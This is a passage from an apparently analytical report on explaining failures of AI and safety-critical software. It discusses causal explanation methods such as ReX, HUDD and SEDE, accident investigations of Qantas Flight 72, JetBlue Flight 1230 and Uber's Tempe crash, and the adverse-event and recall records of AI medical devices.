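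The answer can therefore depend on which variables the causal model includes. For the X-ray with a tube, T1 and T2 are each enough to get the patient flagged, so the pair is the cause. An engineer could add variables for the value each channel passes on through the maximum. T1, being larger, passes on 8, and T2 passes on nothing. If T2's contribution stays at nothing and T1 drops to 0, the score falls to 0.30, and T1 becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a strength, since the added detail shows that someone cares about the mechanism. He also concedes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the "right" one. Two experts could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the cause, so a report that names a cause should also list the causal model's variables.

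### Which pixels were enough?

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies these ideas to image networks. It requires an explanation to be connected to an actual cause and to be sufficient for the output across a chosen set of situations. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) turns a simpler version into a tool called ReX, which uses a model with two levels, the pixels and the answer. An explanation in ReX is a minimal set of pixels that still produces the same answer when ReX masks the rest of the image. According to *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a two-level model never needs frozen variables, so AC2 reduces to the but-for test.

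Finding a truly minimal set is impractical, because the number of possible sets doubles with each pixel. ReX approximates it:

1. It divides the image into four random rectangles, masks them in every combination and runs the network on each result.
2. It gives a rectangle a higher score if the software has to mask little else before that rectangle becomes decisive.
3. It divides the promising rectangles again, down to fewer than ten pixels, and averages the scores over 20 random starting divisions.
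4. Beginning with the highest-scoring pixels, it uncovers the image until the network gives its original answer.

On ResNet50, a widely used network, ReX's explanations for ImageNet photographs covered 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the last step to other methods' maps, the averages were 4.9% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for LIME. ReX took about six seconds per image. On a transformer, a different type of network, its explanations averaged 17% of the image. A picture could also have several explanations. One photograph of a starfish had four, each enough by itself for the network to output "starfish".

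Unlike a heat map, such an explanation has been tested, and the network does give the same answer for those pixels. But the result holds only for the chosen mask, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that almost every image ReX creates is unlike the network's training data.

A missed finding is a more basic problem for ReX. The detector would probably also answer "no collapse" for a fully masked image. If so, the smallest sufficient set of pixels is the empty set, and ReX has nothing to show. Chockler and Halpern argue that the fuller definition can explain outputs such as "no tumor", partly because its users can choose which situations to compare. For the missed collapse, the obvious choice is a set of realistic X-rays of the same patient with larger collapses, which the engineers also used for patching.

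### Grouping failures and feeding them back into safety analysis

Explaining one failure may not reveal which change would prevent many more. Two tools from the University of Luxembourg look for conditions that many failures share. Researchers developed both with IEE, a car sensor maker, on networks that monitor the driver's head, eyes and face.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes the first tool, HUDD. For each misclassified test image, HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score the neurons in every internal layer. It then groups images with similar scores, layer by layer, and keeps the layer that gives the tightest groups. Engineers look at a few images from each group and try to work out what they have in common. With five images per group, they would inspect between 1.5% and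 23% of the failures, depending on the network.

The researchers checked the groups using simulator images with recorded settings. They first listed settings likely to cause trouble, such as a head turned fully to one side. A group passed if its images varied much less than usual in one of these settings and clustered near a troublesome value. For gaze direction, 13 of 15 groups passed, as did 8 of 14 for closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head position. The two remaining head-position groups showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images and were not on the list. These results are good evidence that the groups are meaningful, but a condition shared by a group's images is still only a candidate cause. The study did not test whether engineers draw the right conclusion from the images.

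Retraining provides limited support for HUDD's explanations of the failures. Across six networks, accuracy rose by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points after retraining with images chosen to resemble the groups, but HUDD's advantage over the best alternative was only 0.30 to 2.08 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding more images, whatever the cause of the failures.

The second tool, SEDE, describes the shared condition in words. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events …* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) starts with HUDD's groups of real photographs. A search program adjusts the simulator until it produces varied images that belong to a group, then images on which the network fails, and finally similar images on which it doesn't. Another program compares the failing and non-failing images and writes a rule. For example, the rule might be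 that the network fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from above 45 degrees.

Engineers can test such a rule by generating new images that match it. SEDE started with 31 groups and dropped five, one of them possibly because the simulator could not draw the drivers' jewellery. The researchers generated 500 new images for each of the other 26 groups, following that group's rule. For 25 of the groups, accuracy was significantly lower on these images than on random ones. One head-position network was 87% accurate on random images, but its accuracy was as low as 6.2% under one of the rules. This is much closer to an experiment than HUDD's grouping, because the researchers set the conditions themselves. Retraining with images made from the rules raised the three networks' accuracy by 4.50, 6.07 and 18.65 points, whereas retraining with random images made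 two of them worse.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes the next step, in which engineers estimate how likely each failure scenario is and how much harm it could do, then choose countermeasures. For the runway detector, a rule might be "sun below 10 degrees and distance above 4,000 metres". The maker could collect more such images, add a data requirement for them or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. This would link a failure to a requirement without explaining any of the network's weights, and it may be the most useful link these methods offer. It depends on a simulator that can reproduce the relevant condition. The first search alone took 40 hours with a simple simulator and 200 with a detailed one.

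### Is there only one explanation?

More than one circuit can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer for every input when run alone. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that might carry them out. This search found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure.

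When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had only one explanation. The researchers counted 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't establish which explanation was correct either.

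Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation only needs to be useful for predicting and controlling the network, so more than one can be acceptable. Another is to set stricter standards, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. They accept that their toy networks differ greatly from large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

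For an accident investigation, the first reply is largely right. Overwriting T1 in the failed network on the failed X-ray gives 0.86 whichever circuit an engineer prefers, and the finding that a larger collapse would have been flagged doesn't depend on a circuit. The choice of circuit matters when the engineer generalises, for example by claiming that the detector will also ignore small collapses on the other side of the chest. Two circuits that give the same result on every test image may give different results for those collapses, so the sensible response is to make X-rays that show them and run the whole network on those X-rays.

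### Can patching create states that never occur?

In the patching example, copying T1 alone into the original run produced T1 = 8 with T2 = 0. Perhaps no real X-ray produces that combination, because both channels respond to tubes. The score of 0.86 is calculated correctly, but it may describe how the network behaves in a state it never enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over it. Critics warned that an intervention can activate "dormant" pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism, while the method's defenders answered that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

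That answer is less convincing for an investigator, who has to establish what happened on one occasion. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend copying values from a run on another real input, which tends to disturb the network less than setting activations to zero. Engineers can also check whether the patched combination falls within the range that thousands of ordinary X-rays produce, or patch T1 and T2 together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that an effect on the output does not establish that a component is meaningful. It is safest to use patching to find where the network goes wrong and to base the causal claim on realistic changes to the image.

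### How much of this has reached medicine and aviation?

Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 uses patching, circuits or attribution graphs to explain failures of medical image networks, and there is even less on aviation. Most of the methods come from research on language models, and HUDD and SEDE come from the car industry.

Existing medical work mainly changes the image, not the inside of the network. *3D ReX* (2025) extends ReX to three-dimensional brain scans. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX to decide where to alter a medical image to change its classification. It compares the smallest sufficient sets of pixels with larger "complete" sets, which are both sufficient and necessary. Chockler and colleagues also cite a comparison on brain scans in which ReX performed well but LIME was hampered by patches that had no medical meaning.

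Nothing in the methods prevents a device or aircraft maker from using them. Patching needs the weights, the recorded input and someone who can edit an X-ray or a runway image convincingly. A maker with good provenance records already has the first two. But few published cases from either field are available for comparison, so a maker that offered a patching result to an authority today would have to supply the supporting evidence itself, including the settings, the edited images and the patches that had no effect.

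## How have investigators traced software failures in aircraft and vehicles?

Published accident investigations show what evidence has been enough to explain a software failure. Three cases are especially useful: an Airbus A330 that pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean in 2008, an Airbus A320 that pitched down over the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Both aircraft ran conventional flight control software. The car had to recognise objects on the road, which developers normally use machine learning to do.

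In each case, investigators had to answer five questions:

1. What happened, and in what order?
2. Which component produced which output?
3. Why did it produce that output?
4. Could the same thing happen elsewhere in the fleet?
5. What change would prevent it?

Explainability methods are mainly meant to help explain why a neural network behaved as it did. But safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents, so an explanation is valuable mostly because it shows who else is at risk and what to change. Investigators can sometimes work out both without a full explanation.

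### Why did Qantas Flight 72 pitch down?

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft pitched down again, less severely, nearly three minutes later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

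The flight data recorder showed that the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, had moved abruptly. Investigators ruled out turbulence, the pilots, the autopilot and a fault in the elevators. That left the flight control computers, which push the nose down if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) gets dangerously high. Three sensor units supply this angle. Two minutes before the first upset, one of them had begun to send brief, very wrong values, or "spikes", marked as valid.

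The computers had a procedure for dealing with a faulty unit:

1. Compare the three readings, and if they agree, use the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second reading differs significantly from the others, ignore it and use a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, accept the next readings as valid.

This procedure filtered out almost all the spikes on the flight. But in the last step, the computers accepted a second spike if it was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first one began. On Flight 72 they accepted a reading of 50.6 degrees and calculated an angle of 26 degrees, about the average of the spike and a normal reading of one or two degrees. They responded with 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. Airbus confirmed in simulations that spikes of the recorded size could produce the recorded elevator movements.

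This causal trace is convincing and follows the same pattern as the one for the altitude alert. Investigators took the inputs and outputs from the recorder, identified a possible cause from the algorithm's design, and tested it with a rerun.

The ATSB found it harder to establish how the weakness had got into the design. Airbus had rewritten this part of the algorithm in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests revealed a problem with the first version. Its safety analysis had identified that a falsely high angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down, but not that repeated spikes in the data could cause this. The ATSB considered describing the fault as an incomplete requirement but decided that this was not very helpful, because engineers would realistically have written a requirement to withstand repeated spikes only if they had already thought of them. Perfect links between the existing requirements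 and the code would therefore not have exposed the problem. Nearly 20 years after the rewrite, too little information was available to show exactly why the reviews had missed it.

### What caused the spikes?

Investigators found that the faulty sensor unit's processor had sometimes attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so other computers received an unrelated value as the angle of attack. They never found out what triggered this. They judged a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference each to be unlikely. The remaining candidate was a single event effect, in which a high-energy particle from the atmosphere strikes a chip, but there was not enough evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

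Engineers could not reproduce the failure. The unit had stored no fault messages, worked normally after a restart, and passed extensive tests. The same failure had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. Two of those failures involved the same unit, which suggests a slight weakness in its hardware. Investigators could not determine how many other units contained parts from the same or neighbouring production batches because the available records were not detailed enough.

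Airbus could still prevent a repeat. Eight days after the accident, it told A330 crews to switch off the affected unit if certain warnings appeared. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same sensor failure, and its crew switched off the relevant part of the unit after 28 seconds, which removed the danger of a false pitch-down command. Airbus also changed how the flight control software monitors and filters five measurements, including the angle of attack. Qantas's A330 fleet had an interim version of the changed software by November 2009, according to the ATSB.

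The new software tolerates the spikes whatever their origin, so Flight 72 is good evidence that investigators don't have to explain every component to prevent another accident. But the fix worked because engineers could repair the ordinary, well-understood logic between the faulty unit and the elevators. If a neural network malfunctions for unknown reasons, the same approach needs comparable logic after the network, which a network that moved the elevators directly would not have.

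### What have investigators found about the 2025 A320 event?

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and with the autopilot on. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds and likely happened during a switchover of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

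The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation. NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the board's records, includes its preliminary account in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The investigators sent both flight recorders to their own laboratory and took the ELACs to the manufacturer, Thales, in France, where they observed the examination. In a preliminary assessment, Airbus identified the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". Daniels (2026) writes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that Airbus found a recent software release susceptible to single event upsets, in which a particle changes data stored in a chip. The main suspected cause in 2025 is thus closely related to the one that the ATSB could neither confirm nor exclude after Flight 72.

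EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on 28 November, 29 days after the event and before the investigation had finished. About 6,000 aircraft needed changes, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). A later directive, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), states that the first one banned ELACs with software version L104 and required version L103+ instead. (The ch-aviation article mistakenly gives L104 as the version to install.) EASA was concerned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear.

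ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) explains that the fix for newer aircraft was essentially to reverse a recent update, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) likewise requires operators to replace or modify every affected ELAC. Airlines could respond quickly because they had provenance records of which version each aircraft had, which let them identify the affected aircraft before anyone had fully explained the cause.

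Investigators have not officially determined the cause. The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, but the report identifies only a "possible contributing factor". EASA uses the same words in its 2026 directive, and Daniels describes the investigation as ongoing. The investigators also sent other components to their manufacturers for testing, and Germany's investigation bureau later joined with the sensor maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as its adviser, which suggests that the investigation is not limited to the ELACs.

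Reverting to the earlier software was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the newer version caused the upset. The event was so rare that many months without another would be weak evidence that it did. A more direct test would be to expose ELACs running each version to particle radiation and compare how often they give wrong commands.

Such upsets also limit what engineers can learn by replaying a neural network's failure, because the copy on the ground may not have the same weights as the network had in flight. If a particle had altered a weight in memory during the flight, an intact copy given the same input might produce a good output. The mismatch would be a useful clue, but investigators would notice it only if the aircraft had recorded its network's output.

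### What did the Uber car log before the Tempe crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its separate *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the driving system in more detail.

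The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It put each object into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and then predicted where the object would go. Uber gave the investigators the logged data and a playback of the sensor information, from which they built a timeline. These are its main entries:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
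|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
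| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The log shows what the system output, but explaining those outputs requires knowing how the software was designed. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement. If an object then stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, the software assumed it would travel along its lane. In both cases, the software did not predict that she would be in front of the car until she was almost there.

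Uber also deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software did not brake hard, even to make the impact less severe.

Braking immediately instead of waiting that second would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the logged speeds that ignores any delay in the brakes. The reduction is small because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph. The one-second delay therefore made the crash worse, but the software had already lost more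 than four seconds by predicting the wrong path.

The board mainly blamed the operator rather than the software. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. In-car video showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators.

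### How much did the reruns prove?

The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But the British research centre Thatcham Research reached a similar conclusion on a test track with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy, which makes the finding much more reliable.

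Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is useful evidence that the revised system could handle the same situation. It is much weaker evidence of what caused the crash, because the new version retained an object's earlier positions, no longer held back braking, and included other changes that the NTSB does not list. To find out which change mattered, Uber would have had to make the changes one at a time and rerun the data after each.

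### Why did the car never recognise a pedestrian?

The investigators explained how the software used the wrong classes but not why it assigned them. The NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This explanation does not fit the board's own description of the design. The software could classify people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it did not assume that they would cross. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, as long as it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. The missing crosswalk therefore helps explain why the software predicted the wrong path for the woman, but not why it misclassified her.

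Many other explanations are possible. The bicycle may have hidden the outline of her body, the training data may have included few people pushing bicycles at night, or the lidar may have returned too few points at that distance. The Vehicle Automation Report does not specify what kind of model classified the objects, and it does not describe any heat maps, analysis of neurons or experiments on a network's internal workings.

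Engineers could have investigated the misclassification by editing the recorded sensor data, for example by removing the bicycle and checking whether the class changed to "pedestrian". The result would have helped Uber decide what training data to collect.

The board's conclusions did not depend on why the software misclassified the woman, however. In the final report, the NTSB treats recognition errors as normal in a developing system and faults Uber for not managing the risk they created. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, so Uber should have expected this to happen. This reasoning is sound and led to changes that would help with many kinds of misclassification. It would be less satisfactory if the rest of the software had been well designed. If the car had kept the woman's earlier positions and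 been ready to brake, but still hit her because it classified her as a harmless plastic bag, the central question would have been why it chose that class.

The investigators also depended heavily on Uber. They could check Uber's record of the car's speed and movements against data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. But only Uber's system had recorded the object classes and predicted paths, and Uber supplied the playback. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit also belonged to the group that examined the automation. Manufacturers normally take part in NTSB investigations, and there is no sign that Uber altered anything, but an outside laboratory with the software and raw data could have checked the most important entries.

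### Which evidence answered which question?

The table separates recorded data, design information (including software version records) and reruns (simulations and other tests that recreate the event).

| Question | Qantas Flight 72 | JetBlue Flight 1230 | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Recorded data | Recorded data, still under analysis | Recorded data and video |
| Which component produced which output? | Recorded data and design information | Provisional, from Airbus's assessment | Recorded data |
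| Why? | Design information and reruns for the pitch-down; unanswered for the trigger of the spikes | Open | Design information for the path and braking; unanswered for the wrong classes |
| Could it happen elsewhere in the fleet? | Design information and service history | Software version records | Software version records |
| What change would prevent it? | Design information | Return to earlier software, as a precaution | Design information, with reruns in support |

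Explanation methods do not appear in the table. This is unsurprising for the two aircraft, because engineers can examine conventional software directly. Heat maps were already available by the time of the Tempe investigation, but the investigators could answer their most pressing questions without them.

Investigators could trace the failure largely because Uber had built recognition, prediction and braking as separate stages and the system logged what passed between them. The logs showed that recognition had gone wrong first and that the later stages had made the error worse. A car with a single network that turns camera images straight into steering and braking commands would have no object classes to log. After the same crash, investigators would have a video and a list of commands, and they would have to rely far more on experiments with the network to find out whether it had detected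 the woman.

### What have investigation bodies asked for?

The ATSB ended its report on Flight 72 with lessons for makers of complex systems, several of which concern evidence. It wanted sensor units to check the results of each key stage in processing their output. It also wanted service records to include every reported problem with a critical unit, not just those that led to its removal. It asked for batch codes in the records of important components where practicable, because without them investigators had been unable to work out how many other units might be vulnerable.

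The bureau was writing about conventional electronics, but it expected such issues to become relevant to future investigations as systems grew more complex. Its advice is easy to apply to neural networks. A maker could log the output of each stage, as Uber did, keep every error report, and record which chips and weights the network uses.

The NTSB addressed machine learning more directly in its Tempe report. It wrote that developers must anticipate failures and have "multiple layers of safety redundancy" to control the risks. These demands are more about protecting against a network's errors than explaining them. The NTSB later presented the lessons of the crash to the US Senate in testimony about safely testing and deploying highly automated vehicles.

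Investigators may not have data this detailed in future investigations. The Tempe investigators had a detailed log of object classes because Uber had recorded one for its own development work. According to the final report on Tempe, US federal guidance included data recording among 12 safety elements for automated vehicles, but developers did not have to follow the guidance or submit an assessment. EASA's recording objectives do not expressly require a record of the stages between input and output, where the Tempe investigators found much of their evidence.

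## Can the cause of a medical AI failure be found from reports and records?

In the Tempe investigation, a public agency examined a timeline of the car's outputs. When an AI device misses a collapsed lung, someone at the hospital first has to suspect the device and tell the maker, which then usually investigates its own product. Outsiders learn about the failure mostly from short reports, recall notices and, occasionally, lawsuits.

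### How does a failure reach the regulator?

Suppose the detector gives an X-ray a score of 0.30 and leaves it in the ordinary queue. Hours later the patient is struggling to breathe, and a radiologist who looks at the X-ray sees the collapsed lung. The radiologist may not know that software helped set the queue's order. If someone at the hospital connects the delay to the software, the hospital contacts the maker, which asks for details and decides whether the law requires a report to the FDA. The FDA publishes the reports it receives in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

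Many failures are probably never reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons why clinics underreport device problems: staff don't realise that a device was involved, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people rarely report anything.

Evidence also gets lost before it reaches the FDA. A hospital normally archives the X-ray, along with data on the machine that took it. The score survives only if the detector or the queue software saves it, and the maker may be the only one who knows which version of the model was running. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a MAUDE report contains the names of the device and its maker, the type of event, some dates, and short written accounts of the incident and the maker's follow-up. The score and the model version will generally reach the FDA only if someone mentions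 them in those accounts.

It is also hard to find out whether the same detector has failed in another country. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices use AI, and a product's name could differ between countries. The EU's shared database did not yet cover adverse events, so each member state kept its own records.

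### What do the reports reveal?

Reports often don't show whether the AI was involved. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged 108 of them (25.2%) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may report more diligently, and the database does not record how often each device is used, so these counts don't show that the two products are the most dangerous. Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled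 Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, which made up 5.2% of the devices in its sample.

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 21.9% of reports on medical devices in general. An investigator needs the date to work out which software version was running and the location to check the scanner. The maker may know both, but sometimes it doesn't. In one case that Babic and colleagues describe, a user of the glucose monitor refused to help the company troubleshoot, and the company concluded that it had too little information to investigate.

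The type of event can mislead as well. The database classed two of the 943 events as deaths, but one report said the device was unrelated to the death, and the other gave no sign that it was involved. In another case, HeartFlow's software, which assesses blood flow in the arteries of the heart, gave a patient a false negative result. The company reported an injury, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. HeartFlow could identify the cause without explaining a neural network, but a researcher who counted injuries would have blamed the device.

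Some failures can't be identified from a report on one patient. A device that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that figure have the disease, the device is badly wrong. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers also report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device.

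A manufacturer with good records can learn much more about a failure than the database shows. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. Medtronic's account may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the company declined to explain each incident fully.

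### Do recalls identify the cause?

A recall should be more informative, because the maker has decided that something needs fixing and normally gives the FDA a root cause. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by these causes:

| Stated root cause | Recalls | Share |
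|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the maker | 37 | 23% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Process design | 11 | 7% |
| Process control | 11 | 7% |
| All others | 22 | 14% |

"Software design" could mean that a programmer wrote a faulty line of code or that a network learned from too few small collapses. An engineer would fix these problems in different ways, but none of the study's 42 categories refers to training data or a learned model. The share still under investigation is also much higher than the 9% for other devices the FDA cleared by the same route, possibly because AI devices are newer and more of their investigations are unfinished.

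Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recall events for 60 of 950 devices. Makers attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors, which describes what went wrong but not why. Of the 182, 79 came within a year of clearance, and 108 were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. (An open recall doesn't necessarily mean that the cause is unknown, since the maker may still be repairing devices.)

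A maker can also recall a device whose public records are unclear. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. Reports or safety notices on 18 of the 903 carried the code "insufficient information", and makers had recalled nine of those. They estimated that devices with this code had roughly three times the hazard of a recall as devices without it, but the plausible range ran from 0.90 to 12.87 times, so there may be no real association. A device's unclear report and its recall could also concern different faults.

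### Did AI cause the TruDi injuries?

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

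In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Tuoi Tre News. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

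Both stroke patients are suing in Texas over operations in June 2022 and May 2023. One plaintiff alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the change, and the other alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when an adverse event occurred. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

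The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of a cause. Reports rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (about 2.7 a year) to 100 in four years (25 a year). If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change, but the published figures don't include the number of operations. Publicity about the AI or the lawsuits may also have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

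Timing can't show whether the AI or something else caused an error in the displayed position. A navigation system typically has to match the patient's head to an earlier scan and track the instrument, and an error in either step can put the instrument in the wrong place on the screen. The AI functions that Acclarent described identify anatomy and plan a path. An investigator would first have to find out whether these functions could affect the displayed position, or whether they misled the surgeon in another way, such as by mislabelling an artery.

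The two strokes don't show whether the software was at fault either. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the cases have more in common than the software. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the screen may have shown the wrong position, or the surgeon may have misread a correct one.

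The most direct test would replay the recorded scan and tracking data through the software from before and after the update. If both versions show the instrument in the same wrong place, the AI did not cause that error. If only the newer version does, the update is the likely cause, and engineers could then switch off its AI functions one at a time to look for the source. The public doesn't know whether anyone saved the necessary data. Reuters could not review the surgeon's records or the material supporting the second suit because both are under court protective orders, so the two sides may have better evidence than the public does.

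### What must someone have saved after a missed collapse?

For the collapsed-lung detector, an investigator would have to distinguish at least five possible causes, and each requires different records:

| Possible cause | Records needed | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | The original X-ray at full quality, with its time and exposure settings | Radiologists who don't know the outcome can't see the collapse |
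| Changed scanner | Service and update logs, plus scores and final diagnoses for many patients | The detector finds fewer collapses after the change, in similar patients |
| Software fault | The image as it entered the network (or the software to recreate it), error logs, the score, the threshold and the place in the queue | The image was altered wrongly, or a high score did not move the X-ray forward |
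| Network error | The exact weights and software, the image as it entered the network and the logged score | The X-ray is clear, the input is correct, and a rerun gives the same low score |
| Clinician's decision | What the screen displayed, when the radiologist opened the X-ray, and the first version of the written report | The radiologist saw the flag but waited, or overlooked a visible collapse |

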